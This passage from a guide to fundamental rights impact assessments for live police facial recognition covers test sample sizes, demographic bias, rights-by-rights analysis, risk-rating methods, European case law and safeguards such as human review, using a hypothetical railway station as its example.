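The demographic makeup of the wrong candidates also depends on whose pictures the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results assuming that searches follow the pattern of arrests, and concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But the algorithm still had a large effect. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men made up 27% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and Black women 9%, although they accounted for only about 7% and 1% of arrests in the data used for the calculation.

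Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated it several times. This is a fair defence of the supplier, but not of a police force that still uses the old version. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had argued for keeping the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the problem only days before publication.

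According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. But buying a new algorithm does not by itself change the searches police run. Bot Mutiny reports that almost a year later, inspectors still found the algorithm for retrospective searches more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

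### How large a test must be

"No statistically significant difference" can mean that the software treats groups alike, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. The live test at threshold 55 produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that seven is too few to reveal a difference between groups.

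It nevertheless classes the software as equitable at that threshold, because its criteria allow differences that are not statistically significant. Under this rule, a smaller test is easier to pass. When the testers lowered the threshold to 50, ten people had false alerts and the differences became significant. At 40, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women. The gap probably remains at 55, but false alerts there are too rare for the test to measure it.

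The practical effect of such a gap also depends on the watchlist. With 1,800 images and a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is 0.027%, well within the British police guideline of fewer than one per 1,000 people. That guideline has no force in the EU, and at a station with 100,000 passers-by a day, it would still allow almost 100 false alerts daily.

A test on a small group can find no errors even if the system does make them. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. With 60 volunteers from a group, roughly the number of Black women in the British tests, that limit is 5%. To show with the same confidence that a group's rate is below 1 in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 people from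 that group and no errors.

Comparing two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives about 680 people in each group for miss rates of 10% and 15%, and about 23,500 for false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. Ten walks by one volunteer do not count as ten people, because someone who closely resembles a face on the list may trigger an alert every time. The British testers therefore calculated a rate for each person before averaging across the group.

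A police force cannot recruit 23,500 volunteers from every group, but it can test against a longer list. Suppose the force at the station wants evidence that each group's false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 with its list of 500. It would need 30,000 volunteers per group and no false alerts if it tested with that list. With a list of 50,000 images, the expected rate is 100 times as high, so 300 volunteers per group and no false alerts would support the same conclusion. The longer list should resemble the real one in age, sex and ethnic origin, and the force needs a lawful basis for using those images.

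Six groups of 300 would require 1,800 volunteers, more than four times as many as in the British tests. Several forces could share the work. A force that can test only 60 people per group should publish the upper limit for each group with the result, so that readers don't take a lack of evidence of a difference as proof of equal treatment. It should also decide in advance which groups it will compare. If it makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one will probably look significant by chance.

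The volunteers also have to resemble the people who will pass the cameras. The Berlin police accepted any adult who regularly used the station, and the German government gave no breakdown when members of parliament asked about the volunteers' skin colour, age and sex. The British volunteers were between 12 and 76 years old, so their results don't show how well the system would recognise a missing eight-year-old whose photograph is on the station's watchlist. The force should run its own test at different hours and in different weather, with volunteers wearing glasses, hats and headscarves, and with reference photographs as old as those on its watchlist.

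FRA notes that testers rarely consider accuracy for people with disabilities, and the British tests did not measure it. No police force will find 300 volunteers with a similar rare facial condition, but it can ask disability organisations to help recruit ten or twenty people with different conditions and record how the system handles each face. If the system repeatedly confuses two people with the same condition, the force needs to address the problem. If the system makes no mistakes with ten people, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

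## Judging the effect on each right

Error rates measure how often the software is wrong, but not what happens to the people it flags or how it affects everyone else when it works as intended. FRA found that European police tests before 2019 focused on image quality and error rates and did not assess rights more broadly. It concluded that several problems would remain even if the software made no errors. INCLO argues that perfect accuracy would multiply the risks, because people could no longer count on being anonymous in public.

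An assessor should consider both the harm that mistakes cause to each right and the harm that would remain if the system made no mistakes. Better software reduces only the harm from mistakes. To reduce the rest, the police force usually has to change the watchlist, the location or the instructions for officers, or give up the plan.

### Dignity

Article 1 of the Charter declares human dignity inviolable. The assessor has to look at how people experience the cameras and how officers treat the public. FRA expects some people to avoid railway stations, city centres or cultural events because surveillance makes them uncomfortable, and thinks this could go far enough to affect their ability to live a dignified life. It also warns that many alerts at a public event could stress officers and lead them to treat people badly.

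Police may also penalise people for avoiding the cameras. British media reported that police in London fined a man for a public order offence after he avoided the cameras, although the circumstances are disputed. The assessor should check officers' instructions for when someone turns back or covers their face. Other useful evidence includes training materials, complaints about earlier stops, the number of officers available per alert and interviews with people police have stopped.

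Even a correct alert can lead officers to handcuff someone in front of a crowd when a quiet conversation would have been enough. At the hypothetical station, residents of the night shelter also have fewer ways to avoid the cameras than commuters who can take the tram.

### Private life and personal data

Respect for private life and protection of personal data are separate rights. FRA finds an interference with both when the system first processes a face, when it compares the result with a watchlist, when it stores footage and when the police add someone's picture to the list. It also cites the Hamburg data protection commissioner, who argued that extracting a template from a face increases the intrusion even if nobody compares it with a watchlist.

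People keep some private life in public places. A passenger may be meeting a lawyer or visiting a relative at the shelter. A single scan reveals little about that passenger, but the results from all eight cameras, if kept for twelve weeks, would show when people leave for work, who travels with them and which nights they don't come home.

The right to data protection adds more specific requirements, such as informing people and using their data only for the stated purpose. According to EDPB guidance that FRA cites, a warning sign should stand at a reasonable distance from the monitored area, and people should be able to find further information without entering that area. The assessor can check this by walking every route to the station and noting where a passenger could first read the sign, since a notice inside the entrance hall would come too late.

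The assessor should ask for the deletion and access logs, a diagram of where the data go, and any requests from other agencies to use the system. FRA warns of "function creep", in which an authority starts using data for purposes nobody originally planned. Greater accuracy makes this more harmful, because a system that made no errors could produce a complete record of people's movements.

### Non-discrimination

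Differences in error rates between groups are the best-known problem. FRA attributes them partly to training images in which white men are over-represented, and partly to lighting, because cameras can capture very fair and very dark skin poorly. Some officials told FRA that discrimination was not an issue because the "technology is neutral". The tests in FRA's 2019 paper did not include an analysis of results by ethnic origin, sex or age.

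Officers can add their own bias when they review an alert. FRA cites research suggesting that people tend to overrule algorithms in ways that match their stereotypes. An officer might dismiss a poor match for a woman in a business suit but act on an equally poor match for a young Black man. The force should therefore break down its records of rejected alerts by group.

The choice of location and watchlist could discriminate even if the software recognised everyone equally well. INCLO notes that some authorities are more likely to use face recognition on marginalised communities that police already watch heavily. At the station, the assessor could compare the watchlist with the people suspected of the same offences across the region, and find out which neighbourhoods each entrance serves. If police put only one community's suspects on the list, the operation would treat that community differently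 even if every alert were correct. FRA adds that frequent mistaken stops can damage a whole group's trust in the police.

### Children, older people and people with disabilities

The Charter makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and FRA wants a stricter test of necessity and proportionality for children's biometric data than for adults'. FRA finds it difficult to see how fighting serious crime could justify processing the faces of children below the age of criminal responsibility. But a live system cannot exclude these children, because the software has to process a face before it can estimate an age. The assessment should therefore estimate how many children pass the station, including school groups.

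FRA accepts that face recognition could also help police find missing or abducted children and restore the identity of children who have lost it. Having their identity restored is a right under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. FRA's small survey at border posts indicated that guards frequently encounter children reported missing.

The benefit is less certain for the youngest children. In the research available to FRA in 2019, matches were reliable only if the child was at least six years old in the photograph and the comparison took place within five years. Newer software may do better, but the force should test it before citing missing toddlers as a reason for the cameras. The assessor should also find out how many missing children have been found at stations, and whether railway staff with a photograph could have found them. Even a correct match can harm a runaway child if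 officers return them to a violent home.

Older people are more likely to be missed if their reference photographs are out of date. FRA found no scientific basis for judging how reliable a match is when the photograph is more than five years old. If a man with dementia goes missing and the force uses a nine-year-old passport photograph, the cameras may not recognise him, so officers should ask the family for a recent one.

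The former UN special rapporteur whom INCLO cites on disability also reported that some people whose faces did not fit the programmed standard had been "judged untrustworthy" by systems. Judging trustworthiness is categorisation, so this finding does not show how often a watchlist system would misidentify someone. Even accurate software would not prevent every problem for people with disabilities. A deaf passenger may not hear an officer's order to stop, and officers may mistake an autistic passenger's distress for resistance.

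### Expression and assembly

People in a crowd normally have some anonymity, which FRA considers a necessary part of free expression. Face recognition can remove that anonymity. INCLO extends the concern to places of worship, where identification could reveal people's religion.

The chilling effect can come from fear of a wrongful stop, but some people will stay away from a demonstration because they expect the system to recognise them correctly and don't want their employer or a future government to know they took part. FRA also points out that using the technology at a violent protest can deter peaceful demonstrators.

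This deterrent effect is difficult to measure. INCLO cites a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about surveillance. Interviews can show how surveillance changes behaviour, but not how many people would avoid a demonstration in an EU city, where people may trust the courts more. Within the EU, a German court ruled in 2018 that publishing pictures of demonstrations on social media was unlawful because of its deterrent effect, although the case did not concern face recognition.

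At the station, besides speaking to protest groups, the assessor can compare attendance at similar demonstrations before and during the operation. A small turnout at one demonstration would prove little, since bad weather could explain it. The assessor can also ask people what they think the cameras do, because some people will avoid the square if they believe the system scans it, even though the cameras film only the entrances.

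### Good administration and an effective remedy

Article 41 of the Charter guarantees good administration only in dealings with EU institutions, but the right is also a general principle of EU law that binds member states. People can ask to see their file, and authorities must give reasons for their decisions. FRA asks how police would handle thousands of requests for personal data, and how they would make sure that officers always explain a stop that followed a match. If an officer calls the stop a "routine check", the person stopped has no reason to ask about the match.

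The right to an effective remedy depends on the same information. INCLO cites American reporting that police seldom disclose their use of face recognition, even after false arrests. A passenger who misses a flight because of a false alert may want compensation. FRA stresses that being able to complain to the data protection authority is not enough to satisfy Article 47 of the Charter, because no court is involved. People also need a lawyer who understands the subject, and FRA found very few.

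The assessor can test the complaints process by asking a volunteer to complain about a simulated stop. The force should be able to retrieve both images, the similarity score, the threshold and the officer's reasons, and reply in language the volunteer understands. If it can't, it probably couldn't answer a real passenger's complaint either.

Matches can also affect a criminal trial. In a paper on AI in law enforcement, Casaburo and Marsh (2024) warn that suspects may in effect have to prove a system's output wrong, which undermines the presumption of innocence. Suspects who cannot find out how the system produced the result also lose a fair opportunity to challenge it. Even a correct match shows only that someone was at the station, not that they committed an offence there.

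### Four methods for rating effects

After collecting this evidence, the team has to decide which effects need the most attention. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed a model that divides each rating into parts. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, combines these parts as follows:

- **Likelihood** combines *probability*, how likely the harm is to occur, with *exposure*, how many of the people concerned it could reach.
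- **Severity** combines *gravity*, how serious the harm would be, with *effort*, how hard it would be to overcome or reverse.

Each part has four levels, which the assessor combines in tables that use words instead of numbers. The assessor rates each right separately, without a total score across rights. They balance competing rights and interests only after completing the ratings.

Dividing the rating this way keeps different harms from looking alike. The loss of anonymity at a station affects nearly everyone there but may be mild for most of them. A wrongful arrest affects very few people, but they can lose their jobs, and the harm may be impossible to undo.

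The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, used this approach in a template for FRIAs. Mantelero led the project, and the authority presented the result to the Parliament of Catalonia on 28 January 2025. The template has three parts: planning and scoping, data collection and risk analysis, and risk management. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among those that have adopted the model.

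Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports that, in trials, a team with the right background could complete a first round of assessment with limited effort and without long checklists. This is the developers' account of their own work. The four trials covered education, the management of workers, healthcare and welfare services, so they show little about how the template would perform with a police watchlist.

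HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Its four main elements are an analysis of the context, engagement with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Assessors consider how serious an effect would be, how many people it would reach, whether it is reversible and how likely it is. Because HUDERIA also covers democracy, they can consider the effect on public debate if many people stop attending protests, as well as the loss to each person who stays at home.

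The ALIGNER template, from an EU-funded research project, is specifically for police. Each assessment covers one AI system and one purpose, or several connected purposes. As Casaburo explains, the template lists possible problems under four groups of rights. Assessors write how far each problem applies to their system, and if they say one does not apply, they must explain why. The template states many of the problems in the negative ("The AI system does not...") to discourage people from simply agreeing with each statement.

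Assessors then rate impact and likelihood on five levels each and use a matrix to combine the two ratings into an overall risk of low, limited, serious or critical. In a second, linked form, they describe the safeguards, rate the risk again, and record the department responsible and the timetable.

Some of ALIGNER's definitions leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. A "moderate" impact means people will experience "a prejudice", while a "major" one means "a significant prejudice", and this wording does not clearly separate the two levels. A "possible" risk is one that "probably will" occur, although many readers would take the word to mean something much less likely. A police force should add its own examples to each level before it starts the assessment.

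| Method | What the assessor writes down | Gap for face recognition at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Mantelero's model and the Catalan template | Probability, exposure, gravity and effort for each right, then safeguards and a new rating | None of the four Catalan trials concerned policing |
| HUDERIA | Context, consultation, seriousness, reach, reversibility and probability, with effects on democracy and the rule of law | Written for many legal systems, so the assessor must add the Charter and Article 27 of the AI Act |
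| ALIGNER | An answer to each listed problem, impact and likelihood, safeguards, a new rating, a responsible department and a timetable | No separate sections on dignity, assembly or children |

A police force could assign responsibilities with ALIGNER's forms, add the rights those forms leave out, and use Mantelero's four parts for the ratings. None of the three methods is legally binding.

### Two assessors at the station

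Suppose the station team rates effects with Mantelero's four parts and, before it begins, agrees on the table below, which is invented for this example. Each entry is the midpoint between two levels, rounded up. The team uses the table for likelihood, severity and the overall result.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
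| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

Two team members rate the plan independently. Keller is a police analyst, and Moreau is a lawyer who works with local associations. They start with freedom of assembly and define the harm as people staying away from lawful demonstrations in the square because of the cameras.

| Assembly | Keller | Moreau |
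|---|---|---|
| Probability | Medium. The cameras don't film the square | High. People can't see where the scanning stops, and organisers expect some members to stay away |
| Exposure | Medium. Some demonstrators arrive by train | High. Most of them do |
| **Likelihood** | **Medium** | **High** |
| Gravity | Medium. People can come by another route | High. Some would miss the protest altogether |
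| Effort | Medium. The operation ends after twelve weeks | Very high. Nobody can go back and attend a protest that took place before a vote |
| **Severity** | **Medium** | **Very high** |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | **Very high** |

Both ratings are reasonable. The disagreement about exposure is factual, and the team could settle it by asking demonstrators how they travelled. Keller and Moreau disagree about effort because Keller is considering the loss of people's ability to demonstrate in future, while Moreau is considering the loss of one protest on a particular day. The team can't settle by survey which loss matters more, so it should explain both views in the report.

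For non-discrimination, the assessors define the harm as officers mistakenly stopping members of some ethnic groups more often than other passengers. They expect about 40 false alerts in twelve weeks. The force's test was too small to rule out a difference between groups.

| Non-discrimination | Keller | Moreau |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Low. An officer compares the images before anyone approaches the passenger | Medium. The test can't rule out a difference, and officers may not review all alerts equally carefully |
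| Exposure | Low. There would be about 40 false alerts among millions of scans | Very high. Everyone in the disadvantaged group would face the higher risk on every journey |
| **Likelihood** | **Low** | **High** |
| Gravity | Medium. Most stops would be short | High. For some people, it would be one more in a long series of stops |
| Effort | Low. An officer can apologise and correct the record | Medium. Trust in the police takes time to recover |
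| **Severity** | **Medium** | **High** |
| **Overall** | **Medium** | **High** |

Much of this disagreement comes from whom they count. Keller counts the passengers whom the system would wrongly flag, while Moreau counts everyone who would face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. Since the harm is unequal treatment, Moreau's approach fits the definition better. If Keller accepted it and changed exposure to "very high", the overall rating would rise to "high" even if every other judgement stayed the same.

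The team should rate the plan again after choosing safeguards. Suppose the force agrees to switch off face recognition on days with demonstrations. Moreau lowers the probability of deterrence from "high" to "medium", but not to "low", because some people will not believe that the system is off. According to the table, the overall rating for assembly is still "very high", so a reader who saw only that rating would think that switching the system off had achieved nothing. If the force also visibly covers the cameras, Moreau might lower the probability to "low", which would reduce the overall rating to "high".

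### Whether anyone can score rights

Critics object that such ratings treat rights like business risks. A company can reasonably accept more delay in one project in return for lower costs in another because it bears both, but a wrongly arrested passenger gains nothing when other people's data is well protected. ECNL's guide also warns that reducing a FRIA to a checklist is dangerous, because the assessment is supposed to start a structured discussion about harm.

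Averaging the risk levels also has a mathematical problem. Labels such as "medium" and "high" rank effects but don't measure the distance between them. Suppose one plan has a very high risk for one right and low risks for two others, while another has medium risks for all three. If low, medium, high and very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, both plans average 2 and look equally harmful. If they count as 1, 3, 9 and 27, the first plan averages 9.7 and the second 3. Neither set of numbers is more correct, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice.

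Mantelero uses scales but refuses to combine the results for different rights. He criticises the scoring in a 2021 proposal for HUDERIA by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body. That proposal added together numbers for gravity, the people affected and likelihood. A grave but unlikely harm could therefore receive the same score as a minor one that is almost certain. His criticism does not necessarily apply to the method that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024.

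Defenders of scales reply that assessors make these judgements anyway. A report that calls every risk "limited" without explanation also contains ratings, but nobody can check them. APDCAT argues that its variables and indices turn abstract principles into something an organisation can apply and explain. The station example supports this argument, because without separate ratings for exposure, Keller and Moreau might have argued about discrimination without noticing that they were counting different people.

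Assessors can examine each use of face recognition individually and still use rating scales. In *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a chapter of its 2020 report, FRA says that compliance with fundamental rights cannot be automated and that each use needs its own examination, but also that assessments can follow a systematic approach. Scales are useful as long as the team keeps the written reasons next to the ratings and does not merge the results. If two assessors disagree, the report should publish both ratings, because an average of "medium" and "very high" would represent a view that neither holds.

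The team may therefore use a matrix to decide where to work first, which ratings need better evidence and whether a safeguard has changed the risk to a particular right. A matrix can also help the team compare two versions of the same plan, such as cameras at three entrances or at four, if the same people rate both against the same definitions.

The rating cannot be used to decide whether the plan is lawful, which depends on the AI Act's prohibitions and the legal test of necessity and proportionality. Nor does a "medium" rating make a violation of dignity acceptable, because the Charter allows none. The rating for dignity can only show how urgently the force needs to prevent a violation.

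The team should record benefits separately. If the cameras might find two missing children, the team should write that down with the evidence, but the rating for freedom of assembly should stay the same, because demonstrators would be just as likely to stay away.

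## Testing necessity and deciding whether to proceed

The station force may go ahead only if its use of face recognition meets the five conditions of Article 52(1) of the Charter: it must have a basis in law, pursue a genuine objective of general interest, respect the essence of the right, be necessary and be proportionate. These conditions bind police who handle biometric data under EU law.

It makes sense to check the five conditions in that order, because a plan that fails any one of them fails altogether. If no law permits the cameras, for example, the force doesn't need to estimate how many suspects they might catch.

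### Law, objective and essence

For the first condition, the team needs the text of the national law and a note linking each part of the plan to the provision that permits it. Article 8 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires the national law to specify at least the objectives and purposes of the processing and the data to be processed.

A police force fails at this step if it can cite only a general clause. Some national laws do little more than copy Article 10 of the Directive, which allows police to process biometric data where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The EDPB considers such a clause too vague to authorise face recognition, because people cannot tell from it when the police may scan their faces. An internal police policy does not make up for this lack of detail in the law.

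EU law recognises fighting serious crime and finding missing people as legitimate objectives, so a plan with these stated aims usually appears to meet the second condition. The team should still look for evidence that the plan serves its stated objective, such as open cases and reports that link wanted people to the station. If internal emails showed that shop owners had asked for the cameras to keep homeless people out of the concourse, the search for suspects would look like a pretext and the plan would fail the condition.

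No public benefit can outweigh the essence, or core, of a right. The team should check whether the system affects people regardless of their conduct, whether they can go to court, and whether basic data protection rules still apply. A permanent, searchable record of everyone's journeys would clearly fail this test if people had no access to a court.

The EDPB thinks live face recognition cameras are likely to affect the essence of the right to data protection, because nearly everyone they scan is law-abiding, the police can tell people little about the scanning, and a court can usually review it only afterwards.

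Leaving full review until later is sometimes acceptable. In January 2023, in a case about fingerprints and DNA, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) accepted that the court authorising collection need not examine the evidence against the accused person, provided that national law guarantees full judicial review later. Unlike an accused person, who knows about the case, passengers who never learn that a camera scanned them have no later chance to complain, so clear signs and a working complaints route already matter at this step.

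### Strict necessity

A measure is necessary if nothing less intrusive would achieve the objective. The Directive sets a stricter test for biometric data in police work, permitting processing only where it is "strictly necessary". Several recent judgments explain what police must do to meet this standard.

The January 2023 judgment concerned V.S., a Bulgarian woman charged with belonging to a group that evaded value added tax. Bulgarian law required the police to take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence subject to public prosecution, a category that covers most of the criminal code. V.S. refused to provide them. The court ruled that such systematic collection breaches the Directive unless the authority must verify and demonstrate both that collection is strictly necessary for specific objectives and that a less serious interference would not achieve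 them.

The case returned to the CJEU because the Bulgarian court did not know how to apply this ruling. The police had sent the Bulgarian court little more than the accusation and the refusal form. The CJEU's *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2024) repeats that the assessment must cover the nature and gravity of the offence, any other relevant circumstances, and whether ordinary identity details would be enough. The legal journal eucrim reports that the police themselves must make this assessment.

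In *Comdribus*, the CJEU (2026) applied the same reasoning to suspects. Reasonable suspicion doesn't by itself make it strictly necessary to take someone's biometric data. National law must define the specific purposes, and the police must assess each case and give sufficient reasons, so that the person can decide whether to go to court. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* notes that these rules also cover photographs used for unique identification. But the court allowed France to punish people who refuse, even if they aren't prosecuted for the original offence, as long as the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate.

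The court has also left the police some discretion. According to MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*, a Czech deputy minister had helped an association obtain a subsidy it did not qualify for, and objected to the police keeping his biometric and genetic data. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets law governing retention* reports that the court held in November 2025 that police may decide to retain such data.

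All these cases concern known suspects, not crowds, but they bear directly on watchlists. If suspicion alone is not enough, the station force needs an individual reason to list each of its 450 suspects. "Wanted for armed robbery" would not be enough. A better entry might read: "Wanted for armed robbery. Left his address in May. Two witnesses saw him at the station this month. Visits to his family and checks of his bank account produced nothing. Remove on arrest or after 14 days."

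Passers-by are a greater difficulty, because the police cannot assess each of them before the camera scans them. A critic can argue that if suspicion doesn't justify taking a person's biometric data, it is even harder to justify taking it from someone who isn't suspected of anything. The police can reply that the rulings concern records kept for future investigations, whereas the station system deletes a passer-by's template at once. They can add that a court examines the necessity of the operation as a whole. The rulings do not settle this argument.

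The most useful evidence of necessity is a list of the alternatives the police tried, with dates and results. Phrases such as "would assist officers" or "saves time" suggest that the plan is convenient rather than necessary. The EDPB warns against using the technology just because it exists.

### Proportionality and the Glukhin judgment

A measure can be the only one that works and still do too much harm to be justified. At the proportionality step, the team therefore compares the expected benefit with the harm to everyone affected, including people who have nothing to do with the crime. The team needs figures for both, along with the ratings and the results of consultation.

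In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that a use of face recognition failed the necessity test. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call it the first judgment on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights. The judgment concerns the European Convention on Human Rights, but EU Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights must give at least the same protection.

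On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of this on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them identified Glukhin, but the police had his name in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station and, he said, told him that face recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not giving notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

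Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that they had used it, because nobody offered another explanation for how the police identified him so quickly and the government cited the decree on cameras in the underground. A police force that keeps no records should therefore not expect the lack of proof to protect it.

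The judges strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law. It allowed biometric processing "in connection with the administration of justice", apparently in any kind of case, with no limits on whom the police could target. The government could not point to any authorisation procedure or supervision.

But the decision depended on whether the measures were "necessary in a democratic society", a test that includes proportionality. The judges found face recognition particularly intrusive and required strong justification for its use, with the strongest required for live use. Glukhin's offence was minor, and nobody claimed he had endangered anyone. The data also revealed his political opinions. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found violations of his right to private life and his freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

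The judges expressly declined to decide whether face recognition can be justified in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, sums up the result as "highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights". The judgment therefore doesn't rule out a search for a murder suspect, but using the station's cameras or their recordings to find someone who forgot to register a peaceful protest would be very hard to defend.

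The judgment also reproduces non-binding advice from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that police should use existing recordings of an assembly only to identify participants suspected of serious crimes.

### Six worked scenarios

The EDPB's Guidelines 05/2022 apply these tests to six invented police uses. The EDPB (2023) adopted the final version in May 2023 after a public consultation. According to the AI-Regulation.com commentary *EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement Authorities*, the changes mostly concern human intervention, reliability and the presumption of innocence.

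| Scenario | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A border gate compares a traveller with their own passport | Passes, with safeguards | Clear EU law, one-to-one comparison, and the traveller takes part |
| An officer compares a child with a database of abducted children | Probably passes | Specific national law, use as a last resort, an officer's check, and deletion when the case closes |
| After a riot, police make templates of all the faces in thousands of videos and images | Fails | Only a general law. The files include bystanders and peaceful protesters, and police may keep them for years |
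| A forensic unit compares selected images of a suspect in a serious crime with a police database | May pass | Specific national law, few staff with access, a manual check, and no later use of the templates |
| Police scan a square or shopping centre for people on a watchlist | Fails | Only a general law, and the system processes everyone who passes |
| Police upload a picture to a company's database of faces taken from the internet | Fails | No specific law, and mass collection unconnected with the crime |

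The riot and forensic cases both involve recorded footage, so calling a search "retrospective" isn't enough to determine the result. In the forensic case, an officer first picks out the suspect's image, and the software compares only that face with the database. After the riot, the software processes every face in the files, including those of passers-by. A force searching old footage can often make its search more like the forensic case by first cutting the material to the relevant minutes and places.

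The station plan resembles the watchlist scenario, which the EDPB (2024) rejects because the law in the scenario is too general and because the scanning would be disproportionate even under a better law. The EDPB compares the scanning to taking the fingerprints of everyone who walks to the underground or the bakery. It also doubts that anyone can reliably limit such a system, because people cannot see the restrictions and so will not trust them.

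The station has a specific national law, but this resolves only the first objection. The AI Act, adopted a year after the guidelines, permits live identification for a short list of purposes, so the legislator did not consider it always disproportionate. But an operation with a permitted purpose can still be disproportionate. The guidelines are not binding, and the EDPB accepts that different details can change the outcome. To answer the EDPB's reasoning, the team should therefore explain how its plan differs from the scenario in scale, duration and evidence, and not just cite the AI Act.

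### What each safeguard changes

A plan that fails the necessity or proportionality test may pass in a more limited form. The choice of safeguard depends on which harm the team wants to reduce.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower watchlist | False alerts, and the number of people police may look for | The system still scans everyone |
| Higher threshold | False alerts | Everyone still passes through the scan, and the system misses more wanted people |
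| Shorter hours | The number of people scanned, and with it the number of false alerts | The effect on each person who does pass |
| Immediate deletion | Later misuse, leaks and tracking | The scan itself |
| Second human check | Wrongful stops, if the check works | Scanning, and stops after correct matches |
| Notice and complaint routes | Secrecy, and harm that nobody corrects | Scanning. Notices may also deter people from coming |

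Of these measures, only shorter hours and possibly fewer cameras would directly reduce the number of people scanned. The station plan would involve about 8.4 million scans over twelve weeks, counting each person once a day. If the team's main concern is the loss of anonymity, a second officer in the control room would not address it.

Safeguards also affect one another. A shorter watchlist, for example, lets the force lower the threshold without causing more false alerts. With 500 images and a threshold of 55, the software in the British live test would produce about 40 false alerts in twelve weeks at the station and miss 10.7% of the wanted people who pass. Cutting the list to 50 images and lowering the threshold to 45 would reduce the false alerts to about 28 and the share of wanted people missed to 6.2%. Removing weakly justified names can therefore help the force find the people who remain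 on the list. The force would have to check these figures on site.

The team also needs evidence that templates are deleted, because a supplier may delete them from the main system but keep them in backups or error logs. The team can send a volunteer past the cameras and ask an independent engineer to search for that person's template an hour later.

### When human review becomes a formality

Police usually describe human review as the safeguard that prevents a false match from becoming a wrongful stop. The Directive in principle forbids basing decisions that seriously affect a person solely on automated processing, and the EDPB wants an officer to examine every result critically. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 14 will require two competent people to verify each remote identification separately before anyone acts on it. Police may be exempt if this requirement is disproportionate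 under EU or national law.

An officer can look at every alert without properly checking any of them, partly because most alerts may be correct. With London's live cameras in 2024–25, an officer who approved every alert without looking would have been right 99.5% of the time. As the software improves, officers get less practice at spotting its mistakes.

Time pressure makes this worse, since a passenger may reach the platform within a minute. An officer who rejects a correct match also risks letting a dangerous suspect go. Even a wrong candidate may look convincing, because the software has chosen the most similar face on the list. If the screen shows "92% match" beside the photographs, the officer may rely more on the number than on the faces.

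The overall share of alerts that officers reject is a poor measure of how well they check them, because a low share could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking. The force needs to know what share of wrong alerts officers reject, and it can find out by adding test alerts that pair images of different people who look alike. An officer who approves 12 of 30 such pairs, for example, would let 40% of similar false alerts through. The control room must be able to cancel a test alert before anyone approaches a passenger.

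The logs can contain other warning signs:

- officers approve most alerts within two or three seconds;
- the written reasons are identical from one alert to the next;
- officers need a supervisor's permission to reject a match but not to approve one;
- approvals rise near the end of a shift or when arrest figures are due.

A second reviewer helps only if the two officers decide separately. If each wrongly approves 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 4%. In practice, they look at the same blurred picture and may make the same mistake, so the figure is likely to be higher. If the second officer can see the first one's answer, the figure may be close to 20%.

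The EDPB asks police to record how often human review changes the result, and managers to give officers enough time for the review. At the station, the force could hide the similarity score until both officers have decided. It could also tell them to let a passenger go if they are unsure. If officers still approve many test alerts, the assessment should treat human review as a weak safeguard and estimate wrongful stops from the software's error rate alone.

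### The decision at the station

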